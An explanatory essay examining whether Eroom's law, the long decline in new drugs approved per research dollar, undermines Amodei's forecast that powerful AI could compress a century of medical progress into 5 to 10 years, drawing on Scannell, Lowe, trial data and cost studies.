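# The Eroom's law objection to the medical forecasts in "Machines of Loving Grace"

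## What did Amodei predict about medicine, and what is the objection?

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that sufficiently advanced AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. Critics point out that between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted research dollars halved about every nine years, even though laboratory and computing tools improved enormously. Jack Scannell, then an investment analyst, and his colleagues named this trend Eroom's law in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips. Since better tools did not produce more drugs per dollar in that period, the critics see little reason to expect that more advanced AI will.

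### How a drug gets from idea to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that researchers hope to act on to change the course of a disease. Chemists look for compounds that bind to it, often by automated testing of very large collections. In Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell describes how chemists usually take the compounds that bind, called hits, and repeatedly design, make and test new versions until they have better compounds, called leads. Researchers then test the leads in cells and animals to check that they do something useful and are not obviously poisonous. Finally, the developer chooses a drug candidate to try in people.

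Human trials come in three phases. Phase I establishes safety and dose, Phase II tests for early signs of benefit in patients, and Phase III tests the drug in large numbers of patients to support an application for approval. Ruxandra Teslo writes in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that the early trials are mainly for learning how the drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds, while Phase III is mainly for confirming that the treatment works under defined conditions. Amodei says in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory pipeline.

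About nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials fail, though, as Scannell remarks, nearly all of them had presumably worked pretty well in mice and cell lines. Teslo gives an average success rate of roughly 58% for Phase III, so most of the failures come before Phase III.

### What the forecast assumes

Amodei's forecast depends on what he calls powerful AI, which he summarizes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, and can do anything a person can do working remotely, including using the internet, ordering materials, giving people instructions and directing experiments. It completes tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Millions of copies run at roughly 10 to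 100 times human speed, working on separate problems or together.

The 5 to 10 years start only when such a system exists. In 2024 Amodei thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. In June 2026 he thought powerful AI was still to come, and would be the likely result if AI's scaling laws (the regular gains in capability as computing power grows) held for "only a year or two longer". On that schedule, the 5 to 10 years would start in 2027 or 2028 and end between 2032 and 2038.

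The AI publication Transformer, in *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, observes that no drug labelled as AI-discovered has reached the market, and quotes Amodei's concession that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises". Neither point contradicts his forecast, because its period starts only when powerful AI arrives, which has not happened yet. This also makes the forecast awkward to test, since any delay in powerful AI pushes back the deadline.

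### Why tenfold

Amodei thinks we should estimate the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much a task speeds up when whoever is doing it gets smarter. He borrows the idea of a limiting factor from economics. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He rejects both the view that powerful AI would transform the world in days and the view that it would add very little because real-world data and social obstacles limit the speed of progress.

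Five things limit those returns. Work in the physical world takes time, because cells and animals grow at fixed rates and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose among them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them drastically, except perhaps by speeding up construction of a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. People impose constraints through law, habit and government, including the legal requirements for clinical trials. Finally, physical laws set limits that intelligence cannot change.

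Amodei says the main obstacles in biology are speed, data and complexity, with human constraints entering later, at the trial stage. This concedes a good deal to his critics, but he expects several of these limits to loosen over time. A smart enough AI system might develop laboratory methods that replace live-animal experiments, or improve the science until human trials become cheaper or less necessary.

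Amodei imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that would do everything biologists do. It would design experiments and run them, either through robots or by instructing people as the head of a laboratory instructs graduate students, and it would invent new ways of measuring things. He acknowledges that many biologists expect AI to stay useful only in limited circumstances because it can analyse data but cannot produce more or better data, and he calls this the most common misconception he meets. The comparison with past tools depends partly on the range of work AI could do, because a gene sequencer or a screening robot makes one step of research cheaper but leaves people to decide which experiments are worth doing.

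Amodei bases the tenfold figure on the claim that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, "arguably" drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are broad techniques for measuring living systems or intervening in them, such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing, advanced microscopes, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack a disease. He believes many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from them.

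Amodei gives three reasons. First, a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than random search. Second, many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a natural part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. Third, successful projects often began as scrappy afterthoughts, so ingenuity seems to have mattered more than massive funding. He adds that many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, which would let copies of an AI pursue them in parallel. He cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a proof of principle.

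This evidence is suggestive but fairly thin. The three reasons are observations about famous successes, and Amodei doesn't count the equally clever ideas that failed in the lab. AlphaFold is also a favourable case. Transformer notes that DeepMind could train it on the Protein Data Bank, a huge, standardised collection of structures built up over decades of experiments, and that cancer research has nothing comparable. Turning a discovery such as CRISPR into a medicine also still requires trials. Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

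Amodei predicts a tenfold speedup rather than a hundredfold one because experiments and equipment have what he calls latency. They take a certain time, and researchers must repeat them a certain number of times to learn what nobody could deduce. A century of progress in one year would need too much to go right at the first attempt. He is nonetheless open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is consistent with his doubts about 100 years in one because many lines of research can run in parallel. A line that needs four rounds of animal work at six months each takes two years however many copies of the AI work on it, but thousands of such lines could run during the same two years.

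### The predictions

Amodei calls the result the "compressed 21st century". He warns that his list of what it might contain follows no rigorous methodology and "will almost certainly prove wrong in the details". These are the main entries on physical health.

| Area | Forecast | Amodei's own hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Eradication everywhere depends on poverty and inequality; fast-evolving resistant strains may hold out |
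| Cancer | Reductions of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases "seem possible" | Some rare, difficult cancers may well persist |
| Genetic disease | Prevention of most cases through embryo screening; cures for most existing patients through a safer successor to CRISPR | Conditions that affect a large fraction of the body's cells may be the last to yield |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, quite possibly by relatively simple means | Researchers must first understand the cause; existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
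| Lifespan | A doubling, to about 150 years | Nobody may be able to confirm it within the 5 to 10 years |

Several of these forecasts extend existing trends, some of which support them better than others. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and concludes that human science alone is on track to eliminate most cancer this century. A steady 2% fall compounds to about 64% over 50 years and 87% over 100. Reaching his figure of 95% at that rate would take nearly 150 years, so even 100 years of compressed progress would fall short. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the 20th century, and Amodei treats a second doubling as "on trend". He concedes that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing premature deaths, many of them in childhood, and that slowing ageing will take different interventions.

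### The objection, premise by premise

Different critics supply different parts of the objection. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. The tools of drug research have improved enormously. This is common ground. Scannell cites DNA sequencing, protein structure analysis and computational drug design, and Amodei himself notes that the cost of sequencing and synthesising genomes has dropped by several orders of magnitude.

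2. Over the same decades, approvals of new drugs per inflation-adjusted research dollar fell. Scannell and his colleagues established the trend to 2010, and he describes the years since as flat. AI companies accept the record too: OpenAI, in a document of April 2026, cites Eroom's law and a fall of roughly 80-fold since 1950. Amodei does not discuss the law in his essay's chapter on biology.

3. The share of candidates that succeed in human trials stayed flat. This also comes from Scannell's work. Lubroth's summary of it has clinical success rates unchanged for fifty years despite molecular biology and high-throughput screening, the automated testing of large compound collections.

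4. So experiments and human trials set the pace of medicine, and intelligence does not. Niko McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a direct reply to the essay, argues the laboratory half. Many of today's bottlenecks are "biophysical, rather than computational", he writes: copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells can take a week, and nobody can say without trying it whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium. He leaves clinical trials aside. Teslo argues the trial half, in reply to a 2026 interview with Amodei and not to the essay. The physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky, a guest on the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, names biology's complexity, poor data and misaligned incentives as bigger obstacles than a shortage of intelligence.

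5. So more intelligence will not compress a century of medicine into 5 to 10 years. Transformer comes closest to saying this outright, holding that data and experiments will keep cures from arriving as quickly as Amodei expects. Gary Marcus, in *F Cancer*, a March 2026 post by a longstanding critic of AI hype, calls the idea of doubling lifespan in the next decade "deluded". McCarty does not go this far. He expects AI to speed biology up, provided that researchers first make experiments faster and measurements better.

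The argument draws on two people who were not discussing Amodei's essay. Scannell tells Lubroth that the wilder optimism about AI in drug research is "just preposterous", but he names neither Amodei nor *Machines of Loving Grace*. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes the blog In the Pipeline, was answering Andy Grove of Intel, who wanted drug discovery to learn from the chip industry, when he made his often-repeated point that nobody designed biology from known rules. LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026) set Lowe's reply beside recent comments by Amodei.

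The argument is weakest in the step from the record to premise 4. Flat success rates show that better tools did not help candidates survive trials, but they do not by themselves show why. One possibility is that people kept using good tools to make poor choices. Scannell leans somewhat toward this explanation, since he insists that drug research is "a decision process" and blames many failures on laboratory models that poorly predict what will happen in patients. If bad decisions cause much of the failure, a virtual biologist that chose better models and experiments could help in a way that a faster sequencer could not. If the information needed to choose well exists only in patients, the virtual biologist would still have to wait for trials.

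## What is Eroom's law, and why did better tools not reverse it?

Scannell and his co-authors Alex Blanckley, Helen Boldon and Brian Warrington set out the law in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012). The paper calculates the 80-fold fall in approvals per research dollar from research spending and the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each year. The drug count includes small molecules, the chemically made compounds in most pills, and biologics, which are larger drugs such as antibodies that companies grow in living cells. The spending figures come mainly from the annual survey of PhRMA, the trade association of the big American drug companies. The survey leaves out many smaller firms whose drugs are in the count, so the true number of approvals per dollar was probably somewhat lower.

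Such a ratio could mislead because each year's approvals came from money that companies spent years earlier, when budgets were smaller. The four authors repeated the calculation with a five-year delay between spending and approval, and the decline remained. Approvals per year changed little over the period, so real spending must have doubled roughly every nine years. When spending grows that steadily, adding a delay raises the ratio by about the same proportion every year, so the rate of decline stays about the same.

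*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) repeats the 2012 paper's figures for how much the tools improved. Combinatorial chemistry, which makes many related compounds at once, increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster after the 1970s. The cost of testing a compound library against a target fell tenfold from the mid-1990s.

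The 2012 paper also reported that the success rate of small molecules in human trials stayed flat. Scannell and Bosley write that drugs now fail in trials more often than in the 1970s. On either account, chemists were making far more compounds, but the ones that reached trials were no better.

### Four causes

The 2012 paper proposes four main causes, the first of which is the "better than the Beatles" problem. Drug companies are in roughly the position of someone selling a new pop song that has to be better than the Beatles, when the whole Beatles catalogue is free and nobody ever tires of it. A drug whose patent expires works as well as before and often costs about a tenth as much. In an essay for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell notes that these cheap generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make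 up over 90% now. Companies discovered and launched nearly all antibiotics before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s. Research money has therefore moved to diseases that have resisted treatment, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease.

More intelligence would not remove this problem, because any excellent drug that AI designs will eventually become a cheap generic that later drugs have to improve on. AI could still overcome it by finding drugs that are much better than the old ones. Patients have little reason to regret this cause of Eroom's law, since a large stock of good, cheap drugs is what medical research is supposed to produce.

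The second cause is the "cautious regulator." After thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962, which required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The rules tightened after each later scandal, and regulators rarely loosened them. Scannell told Lubroth that he might now rename this cause, because regulators probably reflect society's expectations, and most people would not want to return to the way doctors treated patients in 1950. Better laboratory tools do not change how much risk the public will accept, though regulatory reform might change how much evidence a trial has to collect.

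The third explanation is "throw money at it", the habit of responding to problems with more staff and bigger budgets. Companies could afford this because returns on drug research were unusually high from at least the 1960s until about 2000, and a big budget signalled status. Scannell thinks the habit has probably weakened since returns began to fall. AI might cut the cost of a given amount of research by doing work that companies now pay people to do, but companies might also respond to problems by spending more on AI.

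The fourth cause, the "basic research–brute force bias", matters most for the argument about AI. The term refers to a tendency to overestimate how far molecular biology and mass screening raise the odds that a molecule will be safe and effective in people. Scannell described the older way of working to Lubroth. In the 1960s the pharmacologist James Black developed beta-blockers for angina by testing compounds on living tissue, which Scannell recalls as a piece of beating guinea pig heart. In the early 1970s Warrington worked with Black on drugs to reduce stomach acid. They tested some compounds in live animals, where they could measure acid production, the drug's passage through the body and its side effects all at once. Each round was slow and covered very few compounds, but it produced a great deal of information.

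By the 1980s and 1990s, companies had largely switched to a faster method. They picked a single protein, searched for the compounds that bound to it most tightly, and left the complicated biology until later. At first, this often produced compounds that bound very well but were bad in most other ways that mattered, and chemists could not fix them afterwards.

Powerful AI has the best chance of fixing the fourth cause, because better judgement could plausibly correct this kind of bias. The hard part is knowing which laboratory tests to trust.

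### Why a slightly better test beats a much bigger search

Scannell and Bosley modeled the problem mathematically. Each candidate has a score, *Y*, on a laboratory test and a true value, *R*, which is how well it would do with patients and the regulator. The company advances every candidate whose score passes a threshold. To advance only the top thousandth, it must screen about a thousand candidates for each one it keeps, so screening more candidates allows a stricter threshold. The test's predictive validity is the correlation between *Y* and *R*. It equals 1 if the test ranks candidates exactly by their true values, and 0 if scores are unrelated to true values.

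They then asked what share of the advanced candidates would really be good enough. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved that share more than screening ten times as many candidates. When good candidates are very rare, as they are in drug discovery, a change of 0.1 can offset a 100-fold change in the number screened. Screening several orders of magnitude more candidates helps a great deal with a good test but achieves almost nothing with a very poor one.

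A simpler calculation shows where the effect comes from. Suppose that *Y* and *R* are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is *r*. Then

*R* = *rY* + √(1 − *r*²) × *E*,

where *E* is random variation that has nothing to do with the test score. A candidate that scores *y* has an expected true value of *ry*, because the *E* part averages zero. If a company screens *N* candidates and takes the one with the best score, its expected true value is *r* times the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws. That maximum is about 3.24 for 1,000 candidates, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million. It grows very slowly, and the company keeps only a fraction *r* of it.

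| Candidates screened | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

With *r* at 0.4, going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 raises the expected value of the winner from 1.30 to 1.54. Keeping 1,000 candidates and raising *r* to 0.5 gives 1.62. The company would have to screen about 23,000 candidates to match that with *r* at 0.4. A fall in *r* from 0.6 to 0.4 cancels a thousandfold increase in screening, more than the 800-fold gain from combinatorial chemistry.

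Running several mediocre tests in a row doesn't make up for lacking a good one. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, where the top tenth of candidates pass each test, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Three successive tests with correlations of 0.6 find one for every 70, and more of the candidates that pass are bad.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that validity fell while biology advanced because good tests fall out of use once they have led to good drugs. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted human results well, so researchers found good drugs with them, those drugs became generics, and companies stopped working on the diseases. The diseases that remain have poor models, which people continue to use because they have nothing better. People often say that researchers have already picked the "low-hanging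 fruit". Scannell and Bosley complain that those who say this rarely define the fruit, and risk measuring how hard it is to reach by how much the research cost. Their own theory implies a definition, which is that the easy diseases were the ones with good models.

The explanation is attractive, but they offer it as a hypothesis. Nobody can measure predictive validity precisely, since that would mean giving people large numbers of drug candidates, including ones that had failed in the laboratory. The mathematics shows that a fall in validity too small for anyone to notice could have wiped out the gains in speed, but it does not show that this happened.

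### Whether AI could improve the tests

Under the same formula, AI could help by predicting human results better. This would increase *r*, and even a small increase would make a large difference. An AI system that only proposes more compounds would increase *N*, as screening robots did.

In his OECD essay, Scannell expects AI to have only a modest effect on the drug industry's productivity in the near term, because AI's best progress has been in chemistry, which is rarely what slows drug research. For many of the diseases that still lack good treatments, the data are "lousy" by AI standards. A laboratory model that cannot pick out good drugs is unlikely to produce reliable data for training an AI to do so.

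He was more positive about AI when he spoke to Lubroth. He still said that feeding it data from poor biological models only increases "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second", but he was enthusiastic about companies that first find a test that captures the right biology and then use AI to run it at scale. Some of these companies start from human data. He thinks quality matters more than quantity and that having both is best, which the table also shows.

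The point about lousy data applies most clearly to programs that find patterns in existing records. Amodei's virtual biologist would also run experiments, and it could start on one large project without waiting for new trials. Scannell and Bosley recommend assembling standard collections of drugs and chemical probes and running them through the laboratory models for each disease, to see which models rank the known drugs correctly. Academics have little incentive to do this work, which Scannell calls "boring and industrial", because it does not lead to papers in *Nature*. Companies hold back because a competitor can copy a target once the first trial results are public, without having paid for the model that found it. Tedium would presumably not be an obstacle for copies of an AI, but somebody would still have to pay for the experiments. The larger limitation is that the method needs some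 drugs that already work in people, so it would help least with diseases that have no effective drugs.

Scannell's other reason for caution is a historical comparison he takes from the writer David Shaywitz. American factories adopted electricity quickly, but at first they replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts. The large gains came over the following 20 or 30 years, as owners rebuilt factories around small motors at each workstation. Scannell suspects that many biotech companies that call themselves AI-native are still at a similar early stage, adding AI to old ways of working. If he is right, even very capable AI could take decades to show its full effect. Amodei could reply that his virtual biologist, unlike an electric motor, would help with the redesign.

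### What cheaper discovery would save

Critics often add that most of the money spent on developing drugs goes on trials, so making discovery free would save little. Figures in *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a report for the US health department, support this argument when counted one way and weaken it when counted in other ways. In these figures, "non-clinical" covers everything before human trials, including animal testing, and the totals include studies that companies run after approval.

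| What the figure includes | Cost per approved drug (2018 dollars) | Non-clinical share | Share for Phases I to III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the successful drug alone | $172.7 million | 7% | 68% |
| Failed candidates as well | $515.8 million | 27% | 61% |
| Failed candidates and the cost of capital | $879.3 million | 40% | 53% |

The non-clinical share rises because only 8.5% of candidates that start non-clinical work reach the market, so the cost of each approved drug includes early work on nearly 12 candidates. The cost of capital, the return investors could have earned elsewhere, also adds more to early spending because that money is tied up longest. The non-clinical figures are fairly uncertain. Companies don't publish what they spend per candidate, so Sertkaya and Berger assumed that non-clinical work costs 44.6% as much as trials, a ratio from an earlier study of confidential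 company data.

Doubling the share of candidates that succeed in trials saves money by halving the number that companies must test for each approval. If better candidates doubled the success rate in Phase II, where most fail, from about 36% to 72%, the cost of non-clinical work, Phase I and Phase II for each approved drug would halve by Sertkaya and Berger's method, which divides the cost of each stage by the chance of getting from there to the market. This would save about $149 million of the $515.8 million, slightly more than the $139 million saved by making all non-clinical work free.

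So once failures are counted, free discovery would save nearly as much as doubling the Phase II success rate, and the claim that it would save little is too strong. But AI that designs molecules makes only part of non-clinical work cheaper, since the animal tests remain. Free discovery would also do less for speed than for cost. By the same report's averages, a drug takes about 117 months from the start of non-clinical work to approval, and 86 of those months come after trials begin, so instant discovery would cut the total by about a quarter.

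### Does the law still hold?

The decline stopped around when the 2012 paper's data ended. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel et al., 2020), a follow-up that Scannell co-wrote, found a modest rise in approvals per dollar after 2010. New approvals ran at 20 to 30 a year until then and have roughly doubled since.

Part of the rise comes from companies turning to rare diseases, which is also one reason the number of eligible patients per new drug has fallen. Many rare diseases have a simple genetic cause, so researchers can identify the right patients and build laboratory models with the same fault. This is decent evidence for the predictive validity theory, because output improved where the models did. But Scannell observes in the OECD essay that genetics has been much less useful for common diseases in which single genes matter less, and these make up a large part of what Amodei expects AI to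 cure.

Scannell told Lubroth that the ratio has been flat overall since 2010, and recent figures from the consultancy Deloitte show no sign of a general recovery. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP boom* puts the average cost of bringing a drug to launch, including failures, at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $2.23 billion a year earlier. The health department's estimate is far lower, and Sertkaya and Berger attribute the difference to other studies' reliance on data from large companies. Returns on research recovered to 7.0% in 2025, but Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* calculates that they would have been only 2.9% without the GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes. The health data company IQVIA (2026) also sees no industry-wide gain in speed or efficiency from AI so far, though it reports better success rates at some smaller companies.

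### What the ratio leaves out

Eroom's law is based on the number of new drugs, regardless of how much good each one does. The mRNA vaccines that let billions of people return to normal life after COVID count no more than a drug that helps a few patients slightly, and neither would a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Amodei's forecasts are about deaths, new cases and years of life, so a handful of exceptional drugs could fulfil several of them with little change in the ratio. Scannell accepts the general difficulty. In principle he would like to count the healthy years of life that new drugs add, but nobody can measure them with any precision.

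The ratio also measures progress per dollar, while Amodei predicts progress per year. Annual approvals held steady while spending grew, so the record does not show an 80-fold decline in the pace of medicine. But it is also a problem for his forecast, because the number of new drugs per year stayed roughly the same despite far better tools and far more money.

Companies also cannot keep up the pace indefinitely by spending more. In the early 1960s the industry's net income was about twice its research budget, but by the time of Scannell's OECD essay the research budget was larger.

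## Have computers, and now AI, raised the share of drugs that succeed in trials?

People expected computers to make drug research more reliable long before anyone sold the software as AI. In February 1974 Science News reported, under the headline "Cancer drugs by computer", that researchers were getting computers to teach themselves to sort compounds by their properties. The magazine reprinted the story in *50 years ago, computers helped speed up drug discovery*. In August 1981 Discover reported that only one in every 8,000 compounds that companies screened reached the market, and that computers "should help lower those odds". A couple of months later, Fortune's cover called the design of drugs by computer at Merck the "next industrial revolution". Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist, recalls the Discover and Fortune articles in LifeSciVC's *Four Decades Of Hacking Biotech And Yet Biology Still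 Consumes Everything* (2017).

Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist and blogger, joined the industry in 1989, near the peak of this enthusiasm. His company had a room full of impressive equipment with "CADD", for computer-assisted drug design, on the door. Lowe (2015) writes in *Tantalising technology* that the chemists down the hall responded by putting up their own sign, which read "brain-assisted drug design".

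The software did help chemists see how a molecule might fit into a protein and search compound libraries on a screen before making anything. Booth credits it with a significant part in many approved drugs, including the HIV drugs saquinavir, ritonavir and indinavir in 1995 and 1996. He is sympathetic to the field, having co-founded Nimbus Therapeutics with one of the leaders of Schrödinger, a company that makes such software. But he also lists projects in which the software worked and the drugs still failed. He calls the trials of drugs against p38, an enzyme involved in inflammation, "a veritable graveyard", even though chemists had designed many molecules that bound to it well.

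Genomics led to another round of forecasts. The chemist Andreas Bender (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, recalls a 2001 prediction of 3,000 to 10,000 drug targets, but by 2017 there were about 667.

Throughout this period, the share of drug candidates that succeeded in human trials stayed flat or fell, according to Scannell's work, so the large improvement promised in the 1981 articles did not happen. The software may still have helped, because companies were moving to harder diseases over the same years and success rates might have fallen further without it.

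### Lowe's explanation

Lowe thinks computers mostly helped with a part of the work that was not limiting drug development. In Chemistry World's *What are the rate-limiting steps in drug discovery?*, he applies an idea from chemistry to his own industry. The rate-limiting step of a reaction is its slowest stage, and speeding up any other stage does little to speed up the whole reaction.

Lowe made the case in more detail in a December 2014 column. By the time a drug reaches Phase III, chemists have answered most of the chemical questions, and their work costs far less than the trials. Some projects take years to get that far, but animal models or toxicity studies are as likely to cause the delay as chemistry. One extra Phase III success every few years would be worth more than anything a company could save on its chemists. So better chemistry matters mainly if it makes drugs more likely to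 succeed in people, and he doubts that it often can. He writes that when a drug fails to work in Phase II, the cause is "almost entirely a biological problem". The molecule may act on its target exactly as the chemists intended without helping the patient.

He thinks unexpected toxicity is mostly biological too. Chemists had hoped to avoid it by keeping compounds within certain ranges of chemical properties, and a 2008 paper from Pfizer seemed to support this approach. A later study from AstraZeneca could not reproduce Pfizer's trends.

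Lowe overstates how little early chemistry costs when he says it can be a "rounding error" next to trials. In Sertkaya and Berger's figures, all non-clinical work accounts for 27% of spending when failed candidates are included. His claim about why drugs fail is better supported. In figures that Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence* cites, lack of efficacy caused 51% of Phase II failures, and 66% of Phase III failures between 2007 and 2010. Safety caused another 21% in Phase III. In other estimates, toxicity causes about half of all failures in human trials, so the split is uncertain, but the two causes together clearly account for most failures.

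Lowe has since made the same argument about AI. *A primer on why computational predictive toxicology is hard* quotes two of his blog posts. In one, he writes that no existing AI system reduces the risk of failure from toxicity or a badly chosen target. In the other, he says that drug discovery most needs improvement in these areas, and that they are also the "most resistant to AI and machine learning techniques".

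The primer explains why toxicity is so hard to predict. ClinTox, a widely used dataset, covers only 1,478 molecules. It labels each one as toxic or not in human trials, without recording whether the drug damaged the liver, the heart or something else. Toxicity can also depend on the patient. Between 1% and 5% of people, depending on ethnic group, have versions of the gene CYP2D6 that make them break down certain drugs slowly, so a normal dose can build up to a dangerous level. A model trained on yes-or-no labels, without information about patients' genes, can't account for such differences, so they end up as noise in its training data.

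AI can already help with dangers chemists know to look for. Abbas Kazimi, the chief executive of Nimbus, writes for LifeSciVC that his team built a model in nine days to fix a compound that risked blocking hERG, a channel in heart cells. Chemists routinely test for this because blocking hERG can disturb the heartbeat. When a danger stops a drug late in development, it is more often one that nobody thought to test for.

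A well-designed molecule may not help patients even if it wins approval. In LifeSciVC, Booth gives the example of renin, an enzyme that helps control blood pressure. The first drug to block it won approval after years of computer-aided work, but did badly in a later Phase III trial.

Thirty years after he started, Lowe wrote in Chemistry World that he saw no inherent reason why accurate computer simulation of molecules should be impossible. He recommended being "a long-term optimist and a short-term pessimist". His posts about AI describe the systems that existed when he wrote them, so they are strong evidence about those systems but much weaker evidence about powerful AI.

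### What counts as an AI drug

Anyone counting the successes of AI drugs has to decide which drugs qualify. Scannell points out in his OECD essay that companies now apply the AI label to methods they have used for decades, such as computational chemistry. Elliot Hershberg, a biotech investor, complains in *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, published in The Century of Biology, that asking whether any "AI drug" has won approval usually leads to an argument about words.

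A trial result's relevance to this dispute depends on which decision the AI made. The AI may have designed a molecule for a target that biologists already trusted, proposed the target itself, or matched an existing compound to a new disease. Success in the first case shows that AI can do chemistry, which Lowe mostly grants. Only the other two cases test his claim that computers do not help with the biology.

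### The trial results

The usual baseline comes from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), which examined the pipelines of "AI-native" biotech companies. Of the 24 molecules that had completed Phase I, 21 succeeded, or about 80–90%. Dubach, in a 2026 blog post, gives the historical average as 40–65%. In Phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate.

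The Phase II result can't support much of a conclusion about efficacy, although critics often quote these findings as good news about safety and bad news about efficacy. With 4 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 12% to 74%, so AI might have greatly lowered the Phase II success rate or doubled it.

The Phase I result is stronger, and critics underrate its importance. If success rates in the later phases stayed the same, raising Phase I success from 40–65% to 85% would multiply the share of candidates that reach approval by 1.3 to 2.1. The companies might have done well simply by picking well-understood targets, but in Levin's extracts from the paper, the authors argue that this is not the whole explanation. A startup with one main drug may also be more willing to call Phase I a success and continue than a large company with many alternatives.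 The higher Phase I success rate will lead to more approvals only if the extra drugs that pass also work in patients.

The individual results are mixed. BenevolentAI used its software to find that three enzymes already blocked by cancer drugs also play a role in itch and inflammation. Its eczema drug then failed to reduce either in a Phase II trial in April 2023, and the company dropped the programme and restructured. MedCity News (2023) also counts an AI-discovered drug from Sumitomo Pharma as a clear clinical failure.

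Recursion tested REC-994, an existing compound that it had matched to a disease of the brain's blood vessels, in 62 patients over a year. The drug was safe, but Fortune (2025) reports little evidence that it worked. Recursion abandoned it in May 2025 after longer follow-up. These failures fit Lowe's account well, since in both cases the software had contributed a biological idea that did not hold up in patients.

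Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the best counterexample. Insilico used AI both to choose the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule. In *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Xu and colleagues described a randomised Phase II trial in 71 Chinese patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of about 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while patients on placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but each of these groups had fewer than 20 people, and the trial mainly tested safety. Many drugs with promising Phase II results have failed in Phase III.

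Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus designed with Schrödinger's software and sold to Takeda, has advanced further in trials. Armstrong and colleagues reported in *JAMA Dermatology* in 2024 that, in a 12-week Phase II trial with 259 patients, psoriasis improved by at least 75% in 68% of patients on one of the higher doses, against 6% on placebo. Takeda announced in December 2025 that the drug had also succeeded in two Phase III trials.

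Whether zasocitinib is an AI drug depends on how one classifies Schrödinger's methods, which rely heavily on simulating physics. Scientific Computing World cites the view that no AI drug has made it through clinical trials, which is true only if zasocitinib doesn't count. Either way, its target, the protein TYK2, was low-risk, since another drug that acts on it had won American approval for psoriasis in 2022. The result is therefore almost no evidence that computers can choose a target, though it is good evidence that they can help design an excellent molecule.

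Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind, has no clinical record to judge because it had no drug in human trials in January 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI*. Demis Hassabis, who leads both companies, said in 2025 that "one day maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI". Trefethen and Dattani start from that remark in a podcast on what AI can do for medicine.

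A drug that finishes Phase II in 2026 usually began as a project several years earlier, so the trial results so far mostly reflect the AI of around 2020. This weakens the case against current systems, but it also means that no trial results show they are better.

### Technologies that did raise success rates

Hershberg accepts that the rising cost of trials is the main cause of Eroom's law, but he argues that new technology sometimes improves a drug's chances. Drugs whose mechanism has support from human genetics are about two to three times as likely to succeed as those without it, and biologics have roughly double the success rate of small molecules. So he asks whether AI can have as big an effect as human genetics and biologics did.

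These examples show that better tools can raise success rates, but they are compatible with a flat average. If a quarter of all candidates became twice as likely to succeed and nothing else changed, the overall rate would rise only from 10% to 12.5%, and a shift toward harder diseases could easily cancel that gain.

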